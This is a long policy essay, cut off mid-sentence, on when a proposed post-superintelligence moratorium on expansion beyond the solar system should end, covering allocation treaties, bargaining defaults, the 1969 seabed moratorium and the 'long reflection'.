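# When a moratorium on cosmic expansion should end, and who could declare the claims settled

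## The proposed moratorium and the question of its end

An expansion moratorium is a temporary ban on sending craft beyond the solar system to claim or use the resources there. A few writers on the long-term future have proposed one, or something close to it, for the period after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. Almost all the matter and energy anyone could ever use lies outside the solar system. Superintelligence might bring it within reach in years or decades, and whoever gets there first might keep it for good. These writers therefore argue that nobody should expand beyond the solar system until humanity has decided how those resources ought to be used.

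A temporary ban needs an end condition, which could be an event, a finding or a date. Advocates of delay have written a good deal about why expansion should wait, but very little about what should end the wait. A condition that is too easy to meet could lift the ban before anyone has thought the matter through. One that is too hard to meet could make the ban permanent by accident, while the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach.

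### Why expansion could be fast

The scenario involves uncrewed probes that can build copies of themselves, and an industry, from whatever material they find at their destination. *Space governance*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares such a probe to an acorn, which turns soil and sunlight into an oak that drops more acorns. One burst of launches could therefore settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle.

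In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see no obvious reason why the seed of a civilisation would have to weigh more than about ten grams. They note that DNA stores roughly 10²¹ bits per gram. Two grams of a medium that dense could hold the wiring diagrams of a million human brains, most of the text on the open web and the genomes of 10,000 species, with room to spare. An acorn weighs about a gram, and most of that is food for the seedling.

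The energy required is also small compared with a star's output. A probe of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 99% of the speed of light, γ is about 7.1, so a one-kilogram probe needs about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. Ten billion probes, roughly one for each galaxy within reach, need 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so it emits that much in about 14 seconds, in line with the "less than a minute" that MacAskill and Moorhouse give. This is a minimum, because it assumes a perfectly efficient launcher and ignores the fuel a probe would need to slow down on arrival, which could multiply the launch mass many times over. Even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, it would equal about four hours of solar output.

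The Sun gives off enough energy for a launch on this scale, but collecting it would take a large industry in space, because Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output. That industry would need machines that can mine, refine and build with little human help. *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, a journal paper on the search for extraterrestrial civilisations, describes how engineers might construct a self-copying interstellar craft from asteroid material, including 3D-printed circuitry for its neural networks. "Imminent" is optimistic, because a plausible design for each part is not yet a machine that makes all of its own parts. The moratorium's advocates expect superintelligence to close that gap. Anyone who doubts that it will do so soon has less reason to worry about an early scramble, but would also lose very little under a ban.

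### Why early claims could be permanent

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks a rule of "seizers keepers" is reasonably likely to prevail in space by default, with the first country or company to grab resources keeping them indefinitely. He uses the phrase in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Earlier land grabs followed something like this rule, and most of the resulting empires fell apart. Two features of interstellar distance might make the outcome in space different.

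One is that a craft already moving near the speed of light is very hard to overtake. Suppose a probe leaves at 99% of light speed and the rest of the world takes a year to react. A radio order to turn back gains a hundredth of a light year on the probe each year, so the order catches up a century after the launch. An interceptor travelling at 99.9% of light speed catches up after about 111 years. The probe could reach any of the ten nearest star systems in around a decade. An order could still reach it shortly after it arrived, and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, discusses probes that would build radio telescopes at their destination to receive further instructions. But the order would work only if the senders had designed the probe to obey it, and a group that had broken a moratorium to launch the probe would have good reason not to.

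The other feature is that star systems may be much easier to defend than to capture, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. Distance weakens the motives for attack and increases the resources it requires, and a defender could surround the system with a cloud of dust, which would almost certainly destroy anything arriving at close to light speed. The two authors acknowledge that they know of no canonical treatment of the question and that popular fiction tends to assume the opposite. If attackers have the advantage, early claims are not permanent, although the prospect of interstellar war is hardly a reason to rush in. If defenders have the advantage, the first distribution of star systems could last as long as the stars do. This would be lock-in, a state of affairs that later people cannot in practice change.

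It would also be lock-in under almost any method of distribution. Forethought's essay points out that first come, first served favours whoever is most powerful at the moment of launch, an auction favours whoever is richest, and a principled scheme makes any mistakes in it permanent. Owners might trade or give away systems afterwards, but the first allocation would still influence the final one. The case for waiting therefore applies even to a well-meaning allocation, which could do the same kind of damage as a malicious one if made too early.

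### Two proposals for delay

The most explicit call for an enforced ban appears in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 forum post by an AI alignment researcher who had visited Forethought. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The name comes from the "night-watchman state", a term popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick for a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does nothing else. The author wants an AI to do that job among nations.

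The post assumes that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, that the transition will take a year or two, and that researchers have more or less learned how to make AI systems trustworthy. In this scenario, a leading power, or preferably a coalition, builds a superintelligence with the narrow task of keeping the peace. It stops invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, prevents or audits rival superintelligences, and resists attempts to alter it outside agreed procedures. National police still handle ordinary murders. If an army masses on a border, the superintelligence first explains that the invasion will fail. If the army invades anyway, the superintelligence destroys its weapons without hurting anyone. The author hopes that the major powers would consent to such a limited role and that it would leave the large questions for a wiser time.

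One of the night watchman's duties concerns space. If Singapore obtained a large part of the reachable universe in exchange for money or natural resources on Earth, the author would regard the deal as illegitimate, because present governments do not speak for future people and do not understand what they would be signing away. If Singapore then sent probes to occupy its share, the night watchman should stop them. It would be the enforcer that a moratorium needs and usually lacks, a body or AI system with both the power and the duty to stop launches.

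The author admits to having no "fleshed-out story" of how parts of space would be "unlocked" to claims over time. The post includes a general procedure for amending or retiring the AI, but no test, schedule or authority for opening space, so an AI built to this specification would have instructions to stop launches but none about when to start allowing them.

One commenter thought the space duty unnecessary because premature claims lapse by themselves. Spain and Portugal, for example, divided the lands beyond Europe between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, but they repeatedly renegotiated it and the rest of the world mostly ignored it. This objection is strong for claims that exist only on paper, but much weaker for a self-copying industry already operating around another star, which the night watchman is supposed to prevent.

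MacAskill's proposal in *How to Make the Future Better* is looser and more conventional. He gives two reasons for caution. First, a country or company that seized unowned resources within the solar system could turn a temporary technical lead into permanent material superiority without using force, since the Sun's full output is about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Second, nearly everything else lies beyond the solar system, and how it is allocated could shape the entire future. He therefore suggests delaying both large-scale resource extraction and settlement, through an outright ban, a requirement of multilateral approval, a non-binding agreement or a norm. The restriction might take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI drives extremely rapid progress in AI itself) or the growth of the space economy to 1% of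 the size of Earth's.

Those triggers determine when a restriction begins. A clause MacAskill suggests for future laws and treaties comes closest to answering when it ends. It would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. An alternative version would permit only journeys that inspectors had verified as scientific. The first version's restriction would end with agreement, though the clause leaves open who must agree and to what, while the alternative has no end condition.

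He doubts that the world will choose to wait. 80,000 Hours is also doubtful, because companies and governments have strong incentives to go ahead and a serious delay may need more multilateral agreement than anyone can get. But the same article argues that governments discount the distant future steeply, so they may make concessions on distant star systems more readily than on asteroid mining or orbital debris, if only to look cooperative. Those concessions will be easy to make only while expansion looks remote. MacAskill expects perhaps a few years between when decision-makers see that settlement is coming and when it happens, and by then the stakes will be plain to all the negotiators.

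### What law and hardware already exist

The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, bars states from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claims of sovereignty. Bennett notes in *Property Rights in a Vacuum* that the treaty leaves open whether this ban applies to private companies. It also leaves open whether anyone may own the resources they extract.

A United States statute of 2015 provides for private rights in space resources, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have since passed laws of their own. Lawyers disagree about how far such rights extend. *Non-Appropriation, No Problem* points to three other legal regimes that forbid sovereign claims yet allow ownership of what people extract, while *Interpreting “Space Resources Obtained”* argues that the American statute may cover only resources somebody has already obtained, without authorising anyone to go and get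 them. This complicates a moratorium, because a company whose probes turned another star's asteroids into factories could keep them in practice, through "seizers keepers", without asserting sovereignty over anything.

Physical control over launches is easier to picture. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate that a leading power could deploy space-based interceptors to attack rockets as they lift off for about $150–390 billion, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. They judge this to be within the means of the United States, which is already pursuing a similarly capable system for missile defence. In the Forethought podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship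 rocket is flying.

An enforcer could use such a system to stop all launches, but a single state could also use it to stop everyone else's while sending out its own probes. Interceptors sized for today's launch sites would not stop a probe that robots had assembled from an asteroid. Enforcement would have to extend to the space industry itself, and whoever ran it would be somewhat tempted to decide that the moratorium was over.

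### Four meanings of "settled"

Advocates of delay want cosmic expansion to wait until the question of the universe's resources is settled, but "settled" can describe at least four different situations.

The claimants might negotiate an allocation. For example, every state able to launch probes could sign a treaty dividing the reachable galaxies in proportion to present population. Launches could then begin the next day without a fight. The division might still be terrible, because people born later would have had no part in the talks and the signatories might have badly misjudged what they were dividing.

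The question could also be settled on its merits, meaning that someone has found the right answer or come as near to it as careful inquiry allows. MacAskill's list of open problems includes whether every person should get an equal share, whether future generations or digital minds count as persons for this purpose, how many star systems should stay untouched as nature reserves, and whether an owner may create beings that suffer terribly. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period of safety in which humanity works through such matters before doing anything irreversible. A nuclear power could reject its conclusions even if they were correct, so a question settled on its merits can remain bitterly contested among the claimants.

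A moratorium could also end on a fixed date, such as fifty years after it began. Limitation periods in ordinary law work in a similar way, extinguishing old claims whether or not a court has heard them. A fixed date would require neither consensus nor wisdom, and nobody could dispute whether it had arrived, but the underlying quarrel might be as bad as it was at the start.

The remaining possibility is to make it safe to expand while the question is still open. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) starts with the prospect of "galactic anarchy", in which settlers set up every sort of society and no higher power enforces contracts or prevents aggression. The remedy in its title is superintelligent surveillance aboard every probe. If rules on board could reliably prevent the worst outcomes and keep later correction possible, expansion could start before the claimants had agreed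 or anyone had found the right answer. The hard problem would then be engineering and constitutional design, because the rules would have to hold for millions of years in places that no one on Earth could inspect.

These meanings give the four positions that follow: the moratorium should end when the claimants have agreed on an allocation, when deliberation is complete, on a date or in stages, or as soon as binding rules can travel with the probes. A treaty could combine them, for instance by setting an end date that applies if negotiations fail.

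## Ending the moratorium when an allocation has been agreed

The most familiar way for a moratorium to end is by treaty. Launches would become legal once the claimants had negotiated and accepted an allocation, which would set out who may use which resources beyond the solar system and under what limits. MacAskill's suggested clause has this form, although he does not specify the agreement's terms.

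### Why agreement is an attractive condition

If star systems belong to whoever arrives first, every claimant has a reason to leave early and travel fast. An allocation removes most of that reason, because a claimant's share no longer depends on when it arrives. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make the same point in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* about homesteading, which is acquiring land by occupying and developing it. Would-be owners compete to occupy the land, and the contest uses up some of the value the land would have yielded.

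A race to claim resources in space could use up a great deal of energy. Raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about three and a half times as much energy. On a journey of ten million light years, the faster probe arrives some 91,000 years sooner. That lead would decide who owned the destination under a first-come, first-served rule, but it would matter far less to an owner whose title was already secure. Forethought's article on probe-borne nightwatchmen considers an extreme version, in which settlers burn most of a star's energy to send out more and faster probes. The article leaves open whether this is physically feasible.

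Agreement is also easy to observe. Ratification is a public act with a date and a text, and an enforcer can check whether the required parties have ratified without judging whether they were wise to do so. This would suit a night-watchman AI with a deliberately narrow job.

The leading power might accept a deal too, even if it expected to win a race. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that a country should prefer 80% of the very large benefits of superintelligence to an 80% chance of all of them and a 20% chance of nothing. The same reasoning applies to galaxies if the government gains less from its second billion galaxies than from its first, as most governments surely would.

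The signatories would not have to agree about what is valuable. A state that wanted to fill its galaxies with people could sign the same treaty as one that wanted to leave its galaxies untouched.

### What the agreement would have to contain

Not every signed agreement should end the moratorium. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a hypothetical treaty of 1700 in which the major powers gave England the whole Milky Way outside Earth in exchange for all its territory in Canada. Hardly anyone today would feel bound by that treaty, and later generations might feel the same about one signed now.

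The moratorium would need a rule about whose consent is necessary. The powers able to launch probes could end the race among themselves, but their agreement would leave out most of humanity. Requiring every state to sign would be fairer but would give each one a veto. The night-watchman post also advises against naming the United States and China in rules for amending the AI, because both may matter little in a century. For the same reason, a treaty could identify the necessary parties by a test, such as the ability to launch probes or a minimum share of world population, applied at the time of signing.

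A treaty that divided only the Milky Way should lift the ban only there, because nearly everything within reach lies in billions of other galaxies, which would otherwise be open to a race. A treaty should also cover the solar system, since whoever industrialised it first could become strong enough to break any agreement about the stars. An allocation of distant galaxies therefore depends on some settlement about the solar system's asteroids and sunlight.

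The agreement would also need to limit what owners may do. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, includes such limits. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and an epilogue describes how people then divide the universe, subject to rules against slavery and torture.

Those rules are harder to write than they look. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a commenter pointed out that the scenario's supplement on space governance treats the definition of torture as an unsolved problem, one that depends in part on what makes an experience negative. One of the scenario's authors replied that advanced AI systems might be philosophically competent enough to work it out, but conceded that building such systems could be very difficult. If that is right, the signatories can either agree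 to vague limits now or wait until the definition is worked out. If they wait, the end of deliberation would determine when the moratorium ends, and signing the treaty would be a formality.

Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* argues that human property rights would not survive superintelligence, because they depend on someone having the power to uphold them. He compares future owners of galaxies to the Aztecs, who were rich but could not stop Spain from taking their gold. Scott Alexander replied that a misaligned AI would leave nobody with anything, but that an AI that followed its developers' published specification might preserve existing institutions, including money. Neither a moratorium nor an allocation will hold without a trustworthy enforcer. That enforcer must keep protecting the weaker signatories after launches begin, because otherwise the strongest party will be free to take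 their shares.

The parties would also have to decide whether anyone may reopen the agreement. If the allocation could be renegotiated at any time, the race would return in another form, with each party building up its strength for the next round, but an allocation that nobody could ever change would preserve every mistake in it. A reasonable draft might fix the boundaries between owners and leave the limits on use open to revision. Revising a limit on use, such as a ban on cruelty, gives nobody a reason to rush to another galaxy. Owners would, however, have to build probes that can receive and follow new rules after departure.

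### Ways of dividing the universe

Equal shares are the obvious starting point for an allocation. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an "Inheritance Day", on which every living person would receive an equal share of all unclaimed resources in space. The shares would be permanent, transferable and distributed only once. Parents would provide for their children out of their own holdings, so large families would gain nothing at the expense of small ones.

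Peterson and colleagues revived the idea as a way for people to keep some economic power once machines outperform them at all work. Human labour would then earn little, while capital would earn a great deal. Redistributing existing capital makes enemies of its owners, but nobody owns the stars yet. The three authors also invoke the Coase theorem, the result that if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, trade will lead to an efficient use of resources whoever owns them at the start. The theorem concerns only efficiency, so someone who starts with nothing to trade may still end up with nothing.

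The reachable universe contains about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way, or roughly 2.4 galaxies of the Milky Way's size for each of a little over eight billion people. But galaxies differ enormously in size and distance, and people would disagree about which differences matter. Someone who hoped to stay in touch with Earth would want a small galaxy nearby, while someone who wanted solitude might prefer one at the edge of reach. Two people can share a cake by having one cut and the other choose. Peterson and colleagues mention extensions of this method to larger groups, but these quickly become unmanageable. Two computer scientists published a procedure in 2016 that works for any number of people, but the bound on its number of steps is a tower of exponents six levels high. A lottery would be much simpler. Everyone could receive a ticket with the same chance of winning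 each galaxy, though the resulting shares would be very unequal.

Any rule based on headcount must also define a person, because otherwise people could gain shares by making copies of themselves.

The main alternative is to divide space according to existing wealth or power. This has little moral appeal, but the powerful are more likely to agree to it. A state that could seize half the reachable universe in a race has no selfish reason to accept a 4% share based on its population. An auction similarly favors the rich. But such a rule rewards whatever people do to become powerful before the division. The supplement to *AI 2040* acknowledges that if people expect shares to follow bargaining power, they will compete for power as superintelligence arrives when they ought to be reducing its risks.

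Whichever way the shares are first divided, the treaty must also decide whether owners may sell them.

### The dispute over tradeable claims

In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, everyone receives some claim to space but may sell it for wealth on Earth. The rich can therefore buy up other people's galaxies, and ownership of space ends up reflecting the distribution of wealth from before superintelligence. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that he and his co-writers kept this material out of the main text because they feared that a discussion of which auction to use for galaxies would put off officials in Washington.

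One critic, who ranked the scenario among the best few per cent of futures to expect, objected in July 2026 that it treats a permanent underclass as tolerable so long as the underclass is rich by today's standards. Most luxuries bring quickly diminishing returns, but the objection rests on the claim that galaxies are different because their usable energy can keep minds running. A thousand galaxies could keep one mind running about a thousand times as long as a single galaxy could. On this view, the poor of the far future would die a thousand times sooner than the rich because of how much money people had in the 2030s.

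The critic compared the plan to the privatisation of Russian industry. In 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could exchange for shares in state companies. The initial distribution was equal, but many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a small group controlled much of the country's industry.

A commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that most people could sell their galaxies even if they wanted to, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a minority of the claims. A rough calculation supports this. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion, so if buyers offered all of them for all the reachable galaxies, one the size of the Milky Way would sell for about $25,000. Many Russians sold their vouchers while inflation was destroying their savings, but few citizens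 in *AI 2040* would need to sell a galaxy to cover living expenses, because they receive an annual dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person by 2035, according to *Introducing Plan A*.

That answers the part of the comparison about poverty, but not the part about ignorance. Russians had little idea what a share in an oil company would be worth, and nobody has any idea what a galaxy is worth. Many people would trade a galaxy they could never visit for a better house. Very low prices would also make the deal less final. If a few investors bought most of the universe for 1% of the world's wealth, or about $250 a galaxy, some later government would probably declare the sales unfair and try to cancel them.

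The critic proposes making claims inalienable, so that owners could not sell their shares, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. The law already treats some valuable things this way. Most countries forbid people to sell their organs, and Americans cannot sign over their future Social Security benefits.

The farther away a claim is, the more its owner loses if it cannot be sold. An owner who stays on Earth could mine a nearby star and have the products shipped home. Nothing could be sent back from a galaxy near the edge of reach, because by the time a probe arrived, the expansion of space would have carried Earth out of range. For an owner with no plans for such a galaxy, the right to sell it may be the only valuable part of the claim. A ban on sales would also be hard to enforce, because an owner could promise to send whatever probe a buyer designed.

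A temporary ban on sales looks better than a permanent ban or no ban. It would give people time to learn what they own, and it would do little harm while the nearest galaxies were still millions of years away by probe. The *AI 2040* supplement considers such a waiting period, though it describes the idea as somewhat paternalistic, and also considers releasing the resources in stages. In any case, the inequality objection applies to one particular allocation. It is a reason to demand better terms, but it doesn't settle whether the moratorium should end when an allocation is agreed.

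### Giving an autocracy a permanent share

Dividing the universe among states rather than individuals could also entrench dictatorships. If shares followed population, China's government would receive about 17% of the reachable universe. One critic of *AI 2040* feared that this could give a single dictator arbitrary power over something like 10⁵² future people, under a deal that other countries had promised to respect. The usual ways in which dictatorships end could disappear if an enforcer protected every signatory's territory and AI systems stayed loyal to the ruler.

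Assigning claims to individual citizens would help little under a government that controls its citizens, because it would also control what they do with their property. Even inalienable claims would give little protection to people who were not free to refuse an order. Limits on use would help more. The discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* mentions exit rights, which would let people leave a settlement they disliked. Exit rights would have to bind every owner, and an enforcer at the settlement would have to guarantee them.

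The same discussion also covered the broader complaint that large parts of the universe would go to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. A defender of the plan replied that people once fought endless wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than most deals. The defender also doubted that any dogma would last more than a few thousand years. Another participant answered that believers could instruct an AI to keep them faithful, and that competition to appear devout would spread the practice. This answer seems right to me as far as it goes, since past toleration worked partly because nobody could stop the next generation from changing its mind.

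Leaving autocracies out of the treaty would avoid rewarding them, but it would also leave them with a strong incentive to race. How much they could demand for staying in depends on what they would get without a deal.

### What happens if the talks fail

A comment under *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* points out that the proposal doesn't specify the default outcome, meaning what happens if negotiators reach no agreement. Negotiators always compare offers with this default. In present-day geopolitics, the last resort is war. Once a night watchman has made war impossible, the default will be something else, and the terms on which the world leaves the night watchman's care may depend heavily on what it is. On Earth, it could be existing property rights without war. Nobody has property rights in other galaxies, so space has no similar starting point.

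A standard model shows how much this matters. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that a few plausible requirements for a reasonable bargain, such as wasting nothing and treating identical parties identically, lead to a single answer. The parties should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the default. Suppose that A and B are dividing 100 units of cosmic resources and that each values every unit equally. If A would get *a* without a deal and B would get *b*, then A's share *x* maximises

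(*x* − *a*)(100 − *x* − *b*),

which gives *x* = *a* + (100 − *a* − *b*)/2. Each side receives its default plus half of what the agreement adds.

If the moratorium continues when talks fail, both sides get nothing from beyond the solar system. An agreement then adds 100 units, and the split is 50/50. Suppose instead that failure ends the moratorium and starts a race, in which A would secure 60 units, B would secure 20, and the other 20 would be wasted. An agreement then adds only the 20 units the race would waste. Each side gains 10, so the split is 70/30. A's technological lead gains A nothing in the first case and 20 units in the second, even though no race takes place in either.

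The default may also be uncertain. If both sides put the chance of a lapse at *p*, A's share is 50 + 20*p*, so A gets two more units for every ten-percentage-point rise in that chance. A therefore has a reason to make the moratorium look fragile, perhaps by building launchers it has no immediate plan to use, while B has a reason to make it look permanent.

Suppose the treaty also requires the consent of C, a party that is content to stay in the solar system. C might be a religious community, a conservationist state or a country that fears what expansion would bring. If C values the continued moratorium as much as 40 units of resources, the default is (0, 0, 40). The agreement then adds 60 units, which the three parties split equally. A and B get 20 each, while C, which did not want to expand, gets 60 (its default of 40 plus 20).

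| If talks fail | Value of the default to each party | Agreed split |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium continues | A 0, B 0 | 50 / 50 |
| Even chance that it continues or lapses | A 30, B 10 | 60 / 40 |
| Moratorium lapses into a race | A 60, B 20 | 70 / 30 |
| Moratorium continues, C content with it | A 0, B 0, C 40 | 20 / 20 / 60 |
| Moratorium lapses into a race, C gets nothing | A 60, B 20, C 0 | about 67 / 27 / 7 |

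C can hold out because it loses nothing by waiting, whereas A and B want to leave. If C valued the moratorium at more than 100 units, no division could satisfy all three, and the moratorium would stay in place. It would also stay in place if C had no use for distant galaxies and A and B had nothing else to offer, which is one way a temporary moratorium could become permanent. Letting A and B proceed without C would remove the veto, along with the protection it gives to people who object for good reasons.

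The numbers are invented, and real governments do not bargain like Nash's idealised parties, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Leading powers should prefer a default in which the ban lapses, weaker ones should prefer a default in which it continues, and both will understand this when they negotiate the ban. As the commenter on the night-watchman post pointed out, major powers may reject a default that leaves them worse off than having no night watchman, so they may have to settle at the outset some thorny questions that the moratorium was supposed to postpone.

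### The seabed moratorium of 1969

Governments have already tried banning the exploitation of unclaimed resources until they agreed on a regime for them. In December 1969 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 2574 D by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. Under the resolution, until an international regime existed, states and companies were not to exploit the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and nobody was to recognise claims there. The resources at stake were mineral deposits, especially polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

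The resolution was not legally binding, and the United States and other countries voted against it, but no seabed rush followed. When an American company, Deepsea Ventures, claimed exclusive rights to a nodule field in the Pacific in 1974, the State Department declined to recognise the claim. Even without the resolution, companies would have lost money mining the seabed, because working at a depth of several kilometres was expensive and metal from mines on land was cheaper.

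States adopted the Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, which treated the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The United States refused to sign, mainly because of the seabed provisions. An agreement in 1994 rewrote much of those provisions, and the convention came into force the same year. It created the International Seabed Authority to license exploration and mining. Arguably, this met the end condition of 1969, after 25 years.

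Yet mining could not start in practice, because the Authority had no regulations for commercial extraction. The states had agreed on who would govern the resource but not on the terms of its use. Adopting those terms requires consensus in the Authority's 36-member Council, so a single member can block them. An expansion treaty could stall at the same point, with the galaxies divided but the limits on their use not yet agreed.

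The 1994 agreement contains a provision for deadlock, known as the two-year rule. If a state whose company intends to apply for a mining licence asks the Council to finish the regulations, the Council has two years to do so. If it misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application based on the existing treaties. In the bargaining model, the rule lets one party change the default from continued waiting to possible mining.

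Nauru invoked the rule in 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations, and the Council set a new target of 2025 and missed that too. The rule's wording partly explains the delay. Some states read it as a duty to approve an application, while others thought the Council could consider an application and still refuse it, so each side could believe that the default favoured it. In the example with A and B, a leader who expects a race will hold out for 70 units and a rival who expects the ban to continue will hold out for 50, but there are only 100 to divide.

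The Council met again from 13 to 24 July 2026 and postponed the mining rules, as Eco-Business reported in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Authority's annual session then closed without agreement on a mining code, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). Fifty-seven years after the resolution, the Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts but has no regulations for commercial mining.

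Meanwhile the parties have moved further apart. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), from the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against mining, counts more than 40 governments that oppose mining in international waters until scientists know more about the environmental risks. They include Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom. These governments no longer treat the wait as a pause before dividing the minerals, because they value the untouched seabed for its own sake, or at least fear the damage. That puts them in the position of C.

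The United States has begun licensing outside the Authority. It never joined the convention, and a 1980 law allows it to issue its own permits for the international seabed. The Metals Company applied for one in 2025. Two contractors, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, have taken the Authority to court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the first contentious case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal. By November the campaign for an outright ban had become part of the preparations for the COP31 climate summit, where, as MiningMX reported in *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026), it faced opposition from commercial interests and major powers.

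The seabed is an imperfect comparison for space. Nodules stay where they are while diplomats argue, whereas galaxies drift out of reach. A mining ship cannot copy itself, and a state that starts early gains a few profitable sites at most, so the seabed offered much weaker temptations than space would. However, the Authority cannot physically stop an American-licensed ship, whereas a night watchman could stop a probe. That would deprive the strongest party of the option that the United States is now using, but it would not make the remaining parties agree. If nobody could break the ban, those content with it would have even less reason to compromise.

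## Ending the moratorium when deliberation is complete

Claimants can agree on a bad division, so some philosophers want expansion to wait until humanity has finished a long reflection on what it ought to do with the universe, whether or not the claimants have reached a deal by then.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord and MacAskill have promoted the idea. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord supposes that humanity has made itself safe from destruction and can take its time deciding what to do next. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the idea, quotes his statement of the goal, "a final answer" to the question of which future is best. If moral questions have true answers, this would be the true one. If they don't, it would be whatever people would converge on through an ideal process of reflection. If convergence is impossible too, Ord would settle for the best compromise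 among the remaining views, and in an endnote he discusses dividing the galaxies between them. In that case the long reflection would end in a negotiated allocation, though the negotiators would know far more about what they were trading.

The main argument for waiting is humanity's record of moral error. *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), a collection by the forum writer MichaelA, includes a 2018 interview in which MacAskill points out that Aristotle, who thought as hard about ethics as anyone of his time, defended slavery. People today are probably making mistakes that are just as serious. MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years, and in another interview that year he suggests a million years. A research agenda by Hilary Greaves and colleagues at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute mentions "perhaps tens of thousands of years". The lowest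 figure is Ord's, which the forum encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* gives as "centuries (or more)".

A million years is 10,000 times as long as a century. None of these figures is based on an estimate of how long any particular question would take to answer, and Ord calls his a guess. MacAskill argues that civilisation might last for billions of years, so it can reasonably spend a tiny fraction of that time on planning. Ten thousand years out of a billion is roughly the same proportion as seven hours out of an eighty-year life.

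Ord writes that humanity need not finish deliberating before moving forward, so long as it is sufficiently confident in the broad shape of its aims before each irreversible step. This condition is more realistic than requiring a final answer, but it is harder to write into a treaty because somebody has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

More recent versions are looser still. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay by a colleague of MacAskill's at Forethought, argues that AI could help people do the necessary thinking in a few years rather than millennia. Its core idea, which it calls modest and even a bit trivial, is that people should think carefully before making decisions that will matter for billions of years. It proposes no test for when they have thought carefully enough. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines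 a viatopia as any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be.

In a reply to Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord describes the process as a continuation of the messy way in which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved people's morals over thousands of years. He would be cautious about making it more formal, because a formal process could get stuck. That caution is sensible, but an informal process has no set end, as a constitutional convention does, so an enforcer would struggle to know when to lift the moratorium. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), doubts that reflection would be a distinct phase. If he is right, it might have to continue alongside expansion.

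### Tests for a finished reflection

The most detailed attempt to say when the reflection should stop is an essay written for a 2022 summer research programme, which describes several signs an enforcer might look for.

One way deliberation could end is through convergence, where people come to share a moral view, or a set of views that fit together, and are highly confident both that it is right and that they know how to act on it. This would be the clearest ending, although everyone could agree and still be wrong.

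Another sign is that people still disagree but their views have become compatible, so they need only negotiate a framework that lets each group go its own way. Some views are not compatible in this way. On totalism, a leading theory of population ethics, a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a critical-level theory, a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, and a life below the threshold reduces the total. Suppose the threshold is 10 and somebody creates a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. The totalist counts a gain of one trillion, while the critical-level theorist counts a loss of nine trillion. Giving each of them half the universe does not settle their disagreement, because the critical-level theorist objects to what the totalist does in the other half.

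A third approach is to end the moratorium once a list of questions has been answered. The essay's candidates include whether the amount of value in the universe is bounded, what kinds of minds are possible, and how people should treat any aliens they meet. A list makes progress visible, and it would work well for questions of physics. But there is no way to confirm the answers to most of the moral questions, so treating them as answered would mean only that people had agreed, which is the same as the convergence test.

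The essay acknowledges that none of this might happen, so it recommends agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as a division of resources or a vote. It also recommends measuring how much people are still changing their views in response to new information and arguments, and continuing the reflection for as long as they are.

This last test is attractive because it does not require the enforcer to know any moral philosophy. Suppose a treaty sets up a large panel and asks its members every ten years whether digital minds should count as much as biological ones. The moratorium ends when fewer than 1% have changed their answer since the previous survey. If people change their minds only after meeting a serious new argument, then

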